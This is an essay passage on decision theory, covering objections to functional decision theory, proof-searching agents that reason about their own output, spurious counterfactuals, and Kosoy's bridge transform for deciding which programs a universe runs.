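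Demski agrees that an account which linked you to the economy would be unsatisfactory, and considers this one of the main obstacles to finding a good one. A blog post from July 2026, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, tries to avoid the obstacle by giving up on the question of when two algorithms are the same. Its agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for isomorphisms between her decision process and other processes in the world. If *f* is her decision function, *g* is the other process's function, and φ translates her inputs and outputs into the other's, they are isomorphic if

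φ(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(φ(*x*))

for every input *x* that φ covers. The translation can leave out most of what either system does. Against a copy in a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the agent only needs to know that both will cooperate or both will defect. She departs from CDT only if an isomorphism is "exploitable", meaning that she expects to do better by acting on it. The post's answer to MacAskill is that nobody has proposed a plausible exploitable isomorphism between a brain and the US economy.

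The central bank meets the condition in the formula, since its rule matches yours once we translate the inputs and outputs. A further assumption in the procedure excludes it. When the agent considers switching to another function, she supposes that the other process would switch to the corresponding one. But if you decided to take one box when either condition held, the bank would still wait for both of its own conditions. A simulation made from you would follow your new rule.

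Several of the tests the post recommends would miss this difference. It counts two sorting programs as equivalent if they sort every list the same way, and suggests trying varied inputs to see whether two processes ever diverge. The bank's rule and yours would pass these tests. The post also recommends randomised trials for anyone who claims to be a predictor, which comes closer to testing whether a forecast follows your decision. The clearest reason to distinguish the simulation from the bank is that somebody made the simulation by copying you. If the theory relies on that reason, it looks a lot like Jessica Taylor's proposal, in which control over distant systems depends on a shared history.

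### One-boxing on a 0.1% chance

Another way to deal with MacAskill's objection is to treat the matter as uncertain. Let *q* be your credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, that a perfect predictor's forecast depends on your output. If it does, you get $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. If it doesn't, the closed box is full with some probability *p*, whichever you choose. As an illustration, the expected payoffs are:

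- One box: 1,000,000*q* + (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000*p*
- Both boxes: 1,000*q* + (1 − *q*) × (1,000,000*p* + 1,000)

The parts that contain *p* are the same in both lines, so they cancel when we subtract. The two remaining amounts in the second line, 1,000*q* and 1,000(1 − *q*), add up to 1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

1,000,000*q* − 1,000 dollars,

which is positive when *q* is greater than 0.001.

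The threshold for *q* is the amount in the open box divided by the amount that may be in the closed one. If the predictor is 99% accurate instead of perfect, the threshold rises only to about 0.00102. Changing the prizes affects it far more, since *q* would have to exceed 0.5 if the closed box could hold only $2,000.

With the usual prizes, even someone who is 99% convinced by MacAskill might take one box. If she gives the remaining 1% to the view that the predictor's simulation depends on her output, her credence is ten times the 0.1% threshold. *Pragmatic FDT* recommends the same kind of weighting, but replaces *q* with the probability that an isomorphism is real.

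But the reasoning also applies to things that FDT is supposed to ignore. In the smoking lesion problem, suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to you and not having the lesion is worth $10 million. FDT recommends smoking, but by this reasoning you should give it up if your credence that the lesion depends on your decision function exceeds 0.0001. A vague suspicion that everything computes everything would then lead to the same advice that FDT's defenders criticise in EDT.

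It is also unclear what *q* is a credence in. Some of your uncertainty may be about ordinary facts, such as whether the predictor ran a simulation or looked at your passport, which you could find out by searching her office. You may also be unsure which philosophical account of computation is right. If one of them is right, *q* can measure your confidence that the predictor's machine meets that account's standard.

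MacAskill claims, though, that once we know all the physical facts, there is nothing left to be uncertain about. Suppose you know every voltage in the foreign calculator, and you also know that nobody has ever settled what its minus sign means. If you then said you were 50% confident that it adds, no observation could confirm this, and nobody could settle a bet on it. You would only be deciding to give the two readings equal weight. You can't find the right weights by counting readings either, because there are infinitely many. The weights would still determine your choice, even though they aren't beliefs about anything. You would take one box if you gave 0.2% of the weight to readings that link you to the predictor, and both boxes if you gave them 0.05%.

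### Predictors who run no copy

Most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running anyone's algorithm. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Others might go by what you did in the past, or paint a box your favourite colour because they know you will struggle to leave it behind. These predictors don't need to be very accurate, because with the usual prizes an EDT agent takes one box if she thinks the predictor is more than 50.05% likely to be right whichever choice she makes.

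On the most natural interpretation, FDT recommends taking both boxes with all these predictors, as it does with the one who bases predictions on eye colour. FDT's defenders would therefore take both boxes in most versions of the puzzle that was supposed to support their theory. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

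Armstrong accepts that FDT recommends taking both boxes when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality, and he thinks the advice is right. If you are Scottish, the closed box is full whatever you do, so you get $1,001,000 by taking both. If you are English, it is empty, so taking only that box gets you nothing. EDT also recommends both boxes if you know your nationality and the predictor's method, because learning that you had taken one box would tell you nothing new about the contents. *Pragmatic FDT* adds that Scots would start taking both boxes once they understood this. The predictor would then be wrong about all of them and would stay accurate only about the English.

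One commenter on MacAskill's paper proposes comparing predictors by how easily you could make them wrong. If you take both boxes, an accurate simulator will have predicted that, but the nationality predictor will still have expected you to take one if you are a Scot. This is close to Carlsmith's point about the whiteboards. It suggests that a defender of FDT can give up one-boxing against the nationality predictor without losing the main intuition behind the theory.

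Demski thinks the distinction may be less clear. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is part of why you take both boxes. If your reasoning had led you to take one box instead, those Scots might have taken one box too. Your choice would then be linked to a small part of the statistics behind the forecast, though perhaps too small a part to change the forecast.

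Human predictors are the most important intermediate case, because people try to read one another. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, you are dying in a desert, and a driver will take you to town only if she thinks you will pay her on arrival. Once you are in town, paying can no longer help you, so under CDT you should not pay. An honest CDT agent who knows she would not pay may therefore be left in the desert.

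*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (July 2026) uses the hitchhiker to argue that FDT is better suited to ordinary life. One commenter objected that the driver only looks at your face, which is nowhere near running your algorithm, so FDT taken literally would also tell you not to pay. Another replied that one human being is probably a fairly good predictor of another. The objector answered that FDT's advice depends on how a prediction works, not on how good it is. To pay the driver, you have to follow what the objector calls the "spirit of FDT", which nobody has formalised well.

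*Pragmatic FDT* suggests that a hitchhiker who can't simply choose to look trustworthy might concentrate on her gratitude until she is sincerely willing to pay. That is sensible advice, but it works through ordinary causes, since her willingness affects the expression the driver sees. A CDT agent who could change her own character in the desert would have the same reason to do it.

MacAskill's own alternative, global causal decision theory, builds on this point by applying CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might want to evaluate. Under this theory, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act while being a cooperative person is the right way to be, because other people can often tell what you are like. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) makes a related proposal but is more sympathetic to FDT. It explains FDT-style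 recommendations as a way of cooperating with your past self. Neither proposal requires the driver to compute your decision function.

### Where the advice changes

If FDT treats simulators differently from lesions, its recommendation must change somewhere between them. MacAskill describes a physical condition *S*, something like the lesion, that makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in the closed box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, because nothing here depends on the agent's decision function. In a second version, *S* has its effect through another person, who checks for *S* and puts the money in the box if she finds it. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend taking one box in this version, because someone is now predicting. He asks why it should matter so much whether the path from *S* to the money goes through a person, and what FDT would recommend if that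 person barely understood what she was doing.

Vaniver, a commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, replies that the person makes no difference because she is reading *S*, which doesn't depend on the agent's decision. FDT therefore still recommends taking both boxes. This seems right, but MacAskill has another version that avoids this objection. He imagines a sequence of cases in which *S* itself gradually becomes more complicated, until it resembles a predictor working out what the agent will do. At some point, a tiny physical change must turn *S* into a system that runs the agent's algorithm, and FDT's advice must switch.

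Armstrong, Demski and Vaniver all answer that sudden switches are normal in decision theory. If two hotels are equally good and you choose the cheaper one, a one-cent price change can make you switch to the other.

The hotel example is not quite the same, because you are nearly indifferent between the hotels when you switch, so switching a little too early hardly matters. In MacAskill's sequence, the supposed advantage of one-boxing jumps from minus $1,000 to plus $999,000 as soon as a perfect predictor starts to count as running the agent's algorithm. Demski's other example is closer, because causal structure can also change suddenly. A tiny gap in a wire is enough to stop a switch from controlling a lamp. But the gap also keeps the lamp dark, whereas in MacAskill's sequence the forecasts and the money could stay the same throughout.

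A credence that rises gradually from 0 to 1 would remove the jump. One-boxing and two-boxing would be equally good at *q* = 0.001, and the difference between them would grow steadily as *q* rose. But this only helps if *q* is a credence in something, and that is hardest to specify in the middle of the sequence.

*Pragmatic FDT* accepts the switch and says there may be several. Its agent takes both boxes against the nationality predictor, and usually against a shrewd person who relies on gut feeling. She takes one box against a predictor that actually simulates her. If she becomes able to detect whether she is in a simulation, she takes one box inside it and both boxes outside. Each change happens where she gains or loses a way to influence the forecast. This explains why the advice should change, but it still relies on a judgment about which predictors her decision process can influence.

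### Near-copies

In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed the attack in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He repeats the examples of MacAskill's calculators and the economy, but he considers near-copies a more basic problem, because a predictor's model of you will rarely be exact. If your function outputs "one box", FDT has to say whether the predictor's slightly different function would have output "two boxes" in the impossible world where yours did. He doesn't see how this question could have an answer, so he thinks FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. He raises the same question about brothers and about successive versions of an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

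The obvious reply is to use probabilities and ask what you would expect the predictor's function to output if you learned that yours output "two boxes". Bentham's Bulldog answers that this turns FDT into a kind of EDT. If the predictor only checks for a gene that is correlated with two-boxing, learning that your algorithm takes one box is evidence that you lack the gene, so you would take one box. You would also give up smoking in the lesion problem.

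We might try to prevent this by counting only correlations between algorithms, since a lesion isn't an algorithm. He answers with a case in which an algorithm checks whether you have the lesion. If you do, it damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Its output is correlated with yours, so under the revised theory you shouldn't smoke. FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that isn't just the correlation between their outputs. That measure also has to ignore irrelevant resemblances, such as whether two people make similar jokes. He doubts that any such measure exists.

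Some near-copies are easier to analyze than he allows. Suppose the predictor runs your exact program but reports the opposite answer in a random 1% of runs. We can separate this predictor into a copy and a source of errors. The copy's output depends on your function and the errors don't, so the calculation is the same as for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. A neural network trained to imitate your past choices is much harder to analyze, because none of its parts has to be a copy of anything in you.

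We can still distinguish the network from a gene by changing the problem. If we raise the prize in the open box from $1,000 to $900,000, you might switch to taking both boxes, and a good imitation of you would switch too. The gene would not change, nor would the output of the algorithm that checks for the lesion. This version of the test by intervention measures more than how often two outputs have agreed, and it gives FDT's defenders a reasonable way to rank near-copies. But FDT's advice depends on what the imitation would do if your function gave a different output while the payoffs stayed the same, and no experiment can produce that situation.

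The same test helps with another of his complaints, that FDT distinguishes between two predictors even when their forecasts are 100% correlated. Suppose one predictor checks for the gene, and another runs a simulation that always agrees with the gene check. If they agree even when people act against their genes, the simulation isn't responding to people's decisions, and an FDT agent should take both boxes against either predictor. If they agree only because nobody has yet acted against their gene, their forecasts would differ when somebody did, so the agent has a good reason to treat the two predictors differently.

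Bentham's Bulldog also describes what he calls a somewhat strange paradox. Someone is psychologically identical to you until a prisoner's dilemma begins, and then she defects. If her choice is settled, you should defect too. But if you defect, you are both running the same algorithm, so you should cooperate. If you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should defect.

The loop depends on letting your choice determine whether the algorithms are the same. Suppose instead that you and the other person are deterministic and have the same inputs. Then you will defect because she did, and according to FDT, your shared function would have done better to output "cooperate". If you aren't deterministic, or your inputs differ, you may never have been running the same algorithm. So the case shows how much depends on fixing the facts about shared algorithms before the agent compares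 her options, but it isn't a contradiction in FDT.

### Fair problems and the bomb

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* leaves the definition of logical counterfactuals to specialists and defends FDT by its results. It considers only "fair" problems, where predictors can simulate the agent's actions perfectly but can't reward her for the theory she holds, and where she knows what simulations there might be. Outside this class, every theory can lose. In Newcomb's Revenge, for example, a predictor puts a million dollars in a box if you would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the simulated agent believes she faces the ordinary problem, a CDT agent gets $1,001,000 and an FDT agent gets $1,000. But reversing the rule makes FDT win by the same amount, so the post argues that such cases cancel out.

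Critics deny that winning shows rationality. Schwarz argues that when the boxes are transparent, taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though the people who irrationally take one usually leave with $1 million. Bentham's Bulldog adds that each theory does best by its own standard of expected utility. A fair problem comes with perfect simulations that the agent already knows about, so the defence takes as given which systems run her algorithm.

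The critics' favourite example is MacAskill's Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she predicted Right. Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take Left, because if your function output "Left", the simulation would have chosen Left and there would almost certainly be no bomb.

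*Pragmatic FDT* points out that an accurate simulation of you has to see whatever you see, including the note, before the predictor knows what the simulation will choose. For the note to be informative, she must have worked out what you would do on reading it, and left it with the bomb only if you would then go Right. The post compares her to a criminal who attacks a company's computers only if he predicts that it will pay a ransom. A company that never pays will almost always be left alone, but will occasionally suffer a disaster. On this view, taking Left is the rare bad result of a good policy, and whether it is rational is an old question about keeping commitments that no longer benefit you.

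Doubts about computation matter far more in Bomb than in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that you value your life at $10 million and that, if the predictor's simulation doesn't depend on your output, the bomb is there whatever you would do. If we ignore the predictor's one-in-a-trillion-trillion error rate, a policy of taking Left costs you $10 million × (1 − *q*) on average, while a policy of taking Right costs at most $100. Left is clearly better only if *q* is greater than 0.99999. An agent with a credence of 99% would take one box in Newcomb's problem but pay $100 to take Right in Bomb.

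MacAskill's objections are therefore in tension. If there is no fact about whether the predictor's simulation runs your algorithm, FDT doesn't clearly imply that you should take Left and burn. This doesn't help FDT's defenders much, since many of them accept that the simulation does run your algorithm and that you should take Left.

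## A program that reasons about its own output

MacAskill's objection assumes that an FDT agent must find out which systems run her algorithm before she can work out what follows from its output. In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov described an agent on the forum LessWrong that skips this step. The agent is a program that searches for proofs about the payoff of each act and takes the act with the best proven payoff. Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, on the same forum the year before.

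### A world without inputs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, imagines a deterministic world that contains a deterministic agent, both written as programs. agent() returns a number that stands for an act, and world() runs agent() and returns a payoff. Neither takes any input, so the code of each determines a single output, just as the rules of arithmetic determine 6,288 + 1,048. The agent has the code of world() and its own code. The task is to write agent() so that world() returns the highest possible payoff, without knowing in advance which program world() will be.

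Newcomb's problem then takes five lines, with 1 for taking only the closed box and 2 for taking both:

```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    closed_box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return closed_box if choice == 1 else closed_box + 1000
```

The program calls agent() once to make the prediction and once to make the choice. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, stresses that the program has no variable that someone could set. If we replace both calls with the agent's code, we get one long calculation with one answer.

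### Searching for proofs

Slepnev's agent works as follows:

1. Go through all proofs up to some maximum length, and collect every theorem of the form "if agent() = *A*, then world() = *U*".
2. Find the theorem with the highest *U* and return its *A*.

The proofs can use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs output.

Suppose agent() = 1. Then the prediction is 1, the closed box holds $1,000,000, and world() returns 1,000,000. Suppose instead that agent() = 2. Then the closed box is empty, and world() returns 1,000. Both proofs are short, and neither depends on how agent() works, so the search finds them.

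The agent therefore returns 1, unless it has also found a theorem that taking both boxes yields $1,000,000 or more. It can't have found one as long as arithmetic proves only truths, because if it had acted on such a theorem, it would have returned 2 and world() would have returned 1,000, making the theorem false. So the agent takes one box and gets the million.

One of its two theorems has a false "if" part, because the agent never returns 2. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever follows the "then", so it is also true that if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000,000,000. Schwarz objected that agents who reason from impossible suppositions could conclude anything. This agent does reason from an impossible supposition, but it doesn't discover in time that it is impossible. If the agent proved that it wouldn't return 2, it could prove in a few more lines that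 returning 2 pays a billion dollars, and would then return 2. So it can't prove what it will do, except perhaps with a proof so close to the maximum length that the extra lines don't fit.

We have just proved what the agent will do, but it can't use our proof. Our proof assumes that arithmetic proves only truths, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't even prove its own consistency. Someone with stronger axioms can predict what the agent will do even though the agent can't.

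### What the agent controls

Nesov asks what the agent's decision is for if the world's output is already settled. He answers that the agent usually can't work out that output directly, but it can make statements about its own output true by acting. When it returns 1, it makes "agent() = 1" true, and its theorem then guarantees that world() = 1,000,000. The agent's output was always going to be 1, but only because its search ends in 1. If we had written different payoffs into world(), the search could have ended in 2.

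That is control through deliberation, which the philosophical arguments about ability and determinism do not rule out. FDT also needs a way to compare acts with the payoffs held fixed. Slepnev's agent makes that comparison using theorems, so it doesn't need a theory of counterpossibles.

The theorems are a weak substitute, though. One commenter imagines that the search finds "if agent() = 1, then world() = 5" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000". The agent returns 2 and gets 1,000, as the second theorem states. But nothing shows that it would have got 5 by returning 1, except that the search found the first theorem.

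Slepnev also warns that the method fails when one agent uses it to reason about another. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) gives the example of a program that always outputs "Low" in a world where the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. Anyone can prove that the program never outputs Medium, and therefore that if it outputs Medium, it gets 3. An adviser who relied on proof search might then recommend Medium. Soares and Fallenstein also ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

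### Five dollars or ten

The same problem can arise when an agent reasons about itself. Suppose an agent receives $5 if it takes a five-dollar bill and $10 if it takes a ten-dollar bill. The web page *5 and 10* informally describes how this can go wrong. The agent supposes that it takes the five, remembers that it always takes whatever is worth more, infers that the five must be worth more than the ten, and then takes the five.

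Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) shows how this can happen with valid proofs. The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given statement is provable. For each act, the agent tries possible payoffs in a fixed order and stops at the first one for which the conditional is provable. Suppose it tries 5 first for the five-dollar bill and 0 first for the ten. The argument applies Löb's theorem to the statement *P*, "the agent takes the five". By the theorem, if arithmetic proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*", it also proves *P*.

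1. The world's code shows that taking the five pays 5, so the agent records 5 for that act.
2. Suppose *P* is provable. Then it is provable that the agent doesn't take the ten.
3. It is therefore provable that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0, because the "if" part is provably false.
4. The agent tries 0 first for the ten, so it records 0 and stops.
5. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.
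6. Steps 2 to 5 show that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. Arithmetic can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it proves *P*.

The agent takes the five. It believes that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, and this is true only because it never takes the ten. Researchers call such a conditional a spurious counterfactual.

Benson-Tilsen works out when this happens. In this example, the agent takes the five whenever the first payoff it tries for the ten is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the five.

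Slepnev's original agent avoids this trap because it collects every proof up to the maximum length, and the ordinary proof that the ten pays 10 beats any proof that it pays 0. But the ordinary proof might be too long. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev adds a long calculation that the world must finish before paying out the ten dollars. A spurious proof in favour of the five can be shorter than an ordinary proof because it doesn't have to follow this calculation. An agent that starts with the acts likely to have short proofs could then take the five, even though nobody deliberately designed it badly. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right act.

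### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed the best-known repair, which researchers call "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent looks for payoffs, it checks whether there is a proof in arithmetic that it won't take some action. If there is, it takes that action at once.

The agent never has to carry out the threat, because doing so would make a theorem of arithmetic false, so arithmetic never proves that the agent will avoid an act. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev uses this to show that each act has at most one provable payoff. If arithmetic proved that taking the ten yields both 10 and 0, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, which it never does. The only provable payoffs are therefore the ordinary ones, so the agent takes the ten here and one box in Newcomb's problem.

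The agent can get the same protection by trying the highest possible payoff first for every act. Soares and Fallenstein's version does this by going through the outcomes from best to worst. Benson-Tilsen proves that if the kind of agent he describes knows only the possible acts and payoffs, no other search order guarantees the best result.

Both repairs depend on the oracle, which no real computer could have. Without one, an agent can play chicken only for a limited part of its search, so the programmer has to know roughly how long the ordinary proofs will be. Benson-Tilsen also dislikes having an agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he isn't sure the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

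Extending the repair to agents that use probabilities is harder still. The counterpart of a spurious proof is an act with probability 0, since an agent can't calculate what to expect given something it considers impossible. One of Slepnev's commenters suggested assuming that every agent has a small chance of acting at random, so that no act is impossible. Slepnev replied that an agent and its copies would have to make the same random choices, which is unrealistic. Suppose an agent normally takes one box, and the predictor's copy of it acts at random independently of the agent. On the rare occasions when the agent takes both boxes, the copy has almost always chosen one, so taking both appears to pay $1,001,000.

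Requiring probabilities to favour true statements doesn't help either. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a world that pays 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that if it takes act 1 it gets 1, and that if it takes act 2 it gets 5. It takes act 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, the first because the agent doesn't take act 1.

Others have hoped to recognise genuine conditionals by their short proofs. The forum post *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a world where act 2 yields 5, and act 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes act 1 only if arithmetic proves that act 1 yields 10. Since arithmetic is consistent, act 1 seems to be worth 10.

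But suppose the agent takes act 1. Then arithmetic proves that act 1 pays 10. It also proves that the agent takes act 1, because that follows from the agent's code. So it proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the payoff is 0. This argument is short, and it doesn't rely on first proving that the agent avoids act 1, which arithmetic can't prove. The agent takes act 2 and gets 5.

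### Whether the agent has to find its copies

In an online discussion, Dai considered how a computer running an algorithm differs from a video replay of that computer. He suggested that a UDT agent can make decisions without answering this question. The agent has a string of code, *S*, and deduces what the statement "*S* outputs *X*" implies about the world. It does not have to decide whether anything in the world is a "causal implementation" of *S*.

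In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai points out that the output of *S* affects any program that calls *S* or a differently written equivalent. The same holds for partial copies, such as a program that matches *S* on only some inputs. Nesov makes the same point about Newcomb's problem by replacing the predictor's call to agent() with a call to agent2(), a program that returns the same number but may look nothing like agent(). If the agent can prove that the two outputs are equal, it proves the same two theorems as before and takes one box. FDT, by contrast, needs someone to draw the connection in a diagram first. Soares and Fallenstein note that this person would have to recognise the same algorithm even in an unfamiliar programming language.

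Proof search also handles MacAskill's calculators. Suppose the predictor's program returns 2 when agent() returns 1, and 1 when agent() returns 2, and world() fills the closed box when the predictor's program returns 2. The agent can still prove that returning 1 pays $1,000,000, without determining whose algorithm the predictor's program runs.

Putnam's rock isn't a problem either. We can label the rock's last minute "one box", but the label isn't part of the world's code, so no theorem about the payoff depends on it. A predictor who predicts from eye colour doesn't call agent() or anything equivalent to it, so the closed box has the same contents in both theorems, and the agent takes both boxes, as FDT recommends.

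The proof search is less useful in the five-line world. A commenter asked Slepnev why the agent shouldn't replace each call to agent() with 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and compare the results. Slepnev admitted that proof search adds little to this unless the world contains a differently written program whose output is provably the same. Such a proof may be hard to find, and there is no general method for deciding whether two programs have the same output. If there is no proof in arithmetic of whether the outputs match or of what the predictor's program returns, the agent can't prove anything about the payoff of either act, and the instruction in Slepnev's oracle version is to "break down and cry".

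An agent can also be worse off for proving what another player will do. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. A human who has heard that the other player, a UDT agent, is a powerful predictor writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. It correctly deduces what each of its acts would pay, but it still earns less than the human, who can't predict it at all.

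### Who writes the world program

A more basic difficulty is that the agent needs a program for the world. Dai proposes treating the physical universe as a program that runs *S* as a subroutine, but physics describes particles and fields, not calls to agent(). To deduce anything about money from "*S* outputs 1", the agent would have to prove that some arrangement of matter, interpreted in a certain way, represents the output of *S*. That interpretation is a mapping from physical states to computational states.

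The agent still has an advantage over one that must choose a single correct mapping. If a predictor consists of Shagrir's gates, a proof can treat them as AND gates or as OR gates, as long as it reaches the right conclusion about the box. The agent cares about the money, and both readings describe the same voltages. But someone also has to specify the agent's preferences in terms of the world program, and Dai calls faithfully translating preferences about the physical universe into that form a "major open problem". Demski believes that suffering depends on which computations a brain runs. If so, an agent that cares about suffering needs an account of implementation to calculate its payoffs.

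The agent is also part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such an agent is smaller than its environment and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. A short program might generate a whole universe from simple laws, but the agent would still have to find where in that universe its own computer is.

Finally, the agent must know *S*. An AI system might have its own source code, but Dai grants that people don't have theirs. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists problems that he believes nobody has definitively solved, including how humans should reason about their correlations with other agents. He said in the earlier discussion that we have only our sensations and memories, and that we seem to need a theory of consciousness to get from those to a description of the thing that has them. He has since said that this makes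 him somewhat suspicious of basing decision theory on algorithms at all.

Even a program with a copy of its code can be wrong about what its hardware is running. If someone loaded a different version, "*S* outputs 1" implies nothing about what the machine will do. A person faces the mapping problem when she chooses what to write down as *S*. Suppose she decides with the gate that we can read as either OR or XOR, and a predictor feeds the same inputs to an ordinary XOR gate. She can infer the predictor's output from "*S* outputs 1" only if she writes down XOR. Dai's agent doesn't have to ask which other things implement *S*, but it starts with an answer to which program it is. A person would have to get that answer from physics, perhaps with something like Vanessa Kosoy's bridge transform, a proposed test for which programs a universe runs.

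## Kosoy's test for which programs a universe runs

Dai's agent needs somebody to write the world as a program and find the agent's code in that program. In late 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a decision theory meant to work without this help. Its agent has beliefs about physics and about what programs output. It uses a formula called the bridge transform to work out which programs its universe runs, including the agent itself.

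Kosoy explained the motivation in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A typical learning agent predicts its own observations. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, not the pixels of a camera, so the agent has to add "bridge rules" that translate one into the other. These rules are much more complicated than the laws.

This can mislead an agent that prefers simple hypotheses. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. "Every pixel is black" is a short description, so the robot may take seriously the idea that a constant of physics changes whenever all the pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss that idea at once, since nothing about the camera is special.

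Kosoy's agent instead describes the universe from the outside and searches it for its own source code. If the universe is running that code on a certain input, the agent expects to observe that input. The agent therefore needs a test for whether a universe is running a program.

### Beliefs about mathematics and physics together

Let Γ be the set of all ways to assign an output to every program the agent cares about. Most of these assignments are wrong, such as one that gives 42 as the output of a program that multiplies 7 by 9. Let Φ be the set of possible physical histories of the universe. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the assignment and the history, so it concerns pairs (γ, φ). For example, someone who types a hard sum into a calculator knows neither the answer nor what the screen will show, but she believes the two will match.

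The agent's beliefs are sets of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that sees one bit a day and has a good theory of the even-numbered days but none of the odd ones. If it assumes that the odd bits are like coin tosses and they actually follow some other pattern, ordinary updating can stop it from learning even the pattern on the even days. So it keeps a set that includes every distribution over the odd bits, and judges each option by its worst expected result across the set. Economists call uncertainty that can't be given a probability Knightian uncertainty.

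### The bridge transform

The idea behind the test is that a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. To express this, the bridge transform adds to each pair a third item, the set α of assignments that the physical history leaves open. A program counts as running if every assignment in α gives it the same output. If they give it different outputs, nothing physical depends on which output is right.

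This standard makes it hard for a program *not* to run. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which presents and revises the theory, again uses the example of 7 × 9. The universe would not compute it only if nobody could ever work it out on a calculator or in their head, and nobody could ever arrange 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

Let Θ be the agent's hypothesis, a set of distributions over pairs (γ, φ). The distributions may add up to less than 1, and if Θ contains one of them, it also contains every smaller one. The bridge transform of Θ is the set of all distributions ω over triples (γ, α, φ) that meet two conditions:

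1. ω gives weight only to triples in which γ is in α.
2. Take any rule *s* that replaces assignments with other assignments. Apply *s* to the γ in every triple, delete the triples in which *s*(γ) is not in α, and then drop α from the rest. Whichever rule we choose, the result must belong to Θ.

Condition 1 keeps the physical world from excluding the correct assignment, which would be a contradiction. Condition 2 stops α from being too large. If a history leaves an output open, the agent must consider that output possible together with that same history.

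### One program and one tape

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. The universe is a tape with a single digit on it.

Suppose first that the tape holds the program's output, so the only possible pairs of output and digit are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Consider the triple with output 0, 0 on the tape, and both outputs left open in α. It fails because a rule that changes 0 to 1 would give output 1 with 0 on the tape, which the hypothesis excludes. If α contains only 0, the same rule gives an output outside α, so we delete the resulting triple and nothing conflicts with the hypothesis. Only triples with a single open output survive, so the program is certainly running.

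If the tape instead shows 0 whatever the program outputs, the possible pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 0). A triple that leaves both outputs open now passes, because changing the output gives another possible pair. But a triple that leaves only one output open passes too, so the agent can't tell whether the program is running.

If the physical distributions for the two outputs partly overlap, Kosoy says the size of the overlap determines the probability that the program is running. Suppose the tape copies the output correctly 90% of the time. It then shows 0 with probability 0.9 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.1 if the output is 1. The two distributions share 0.1 of their weight on each digit, or 0.2 in total, so the program runs with probability at least 0.8.

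| What the tape shows | Highest probability that the program runs | Highest probability that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The output | 1 | 0 |
| The output, 90% of the time | 1 | 0.2 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column is always 1, as *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out, so only the right-hand column is informative.

The constant tape also shows why the theory needs sets of distributions. Suppose the agent were exactly 50% confident of each output. If any weight lay on triples that leave both outputs open, a rule turning 1 into 0, or 0 into 1, would raise one output above 50%, which the hypothesis doesn't allow. So no weight could lie on those triples, and the program would count as running even though the tape has nothing to do with it.

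### A rock, a copy and a tray of eggs

We can apply the test to some cases that philosophers and decision theorists argue about. The answers in this part are inferences, not claims that Kosoy and Appel make.

Suppose we use Putnam's method to label a rock's states over the last minute with the output of a program, and nobody knows what that output is. If the output had been different, we would have needed a different label, but the rock's states would have been the same. So the rock, like the constant tape, gives the agent no reason to think the program is running. But the agent can't be sure that the program isn't running, so the test blocks Putnam's argument without showing that his conclusion is false.

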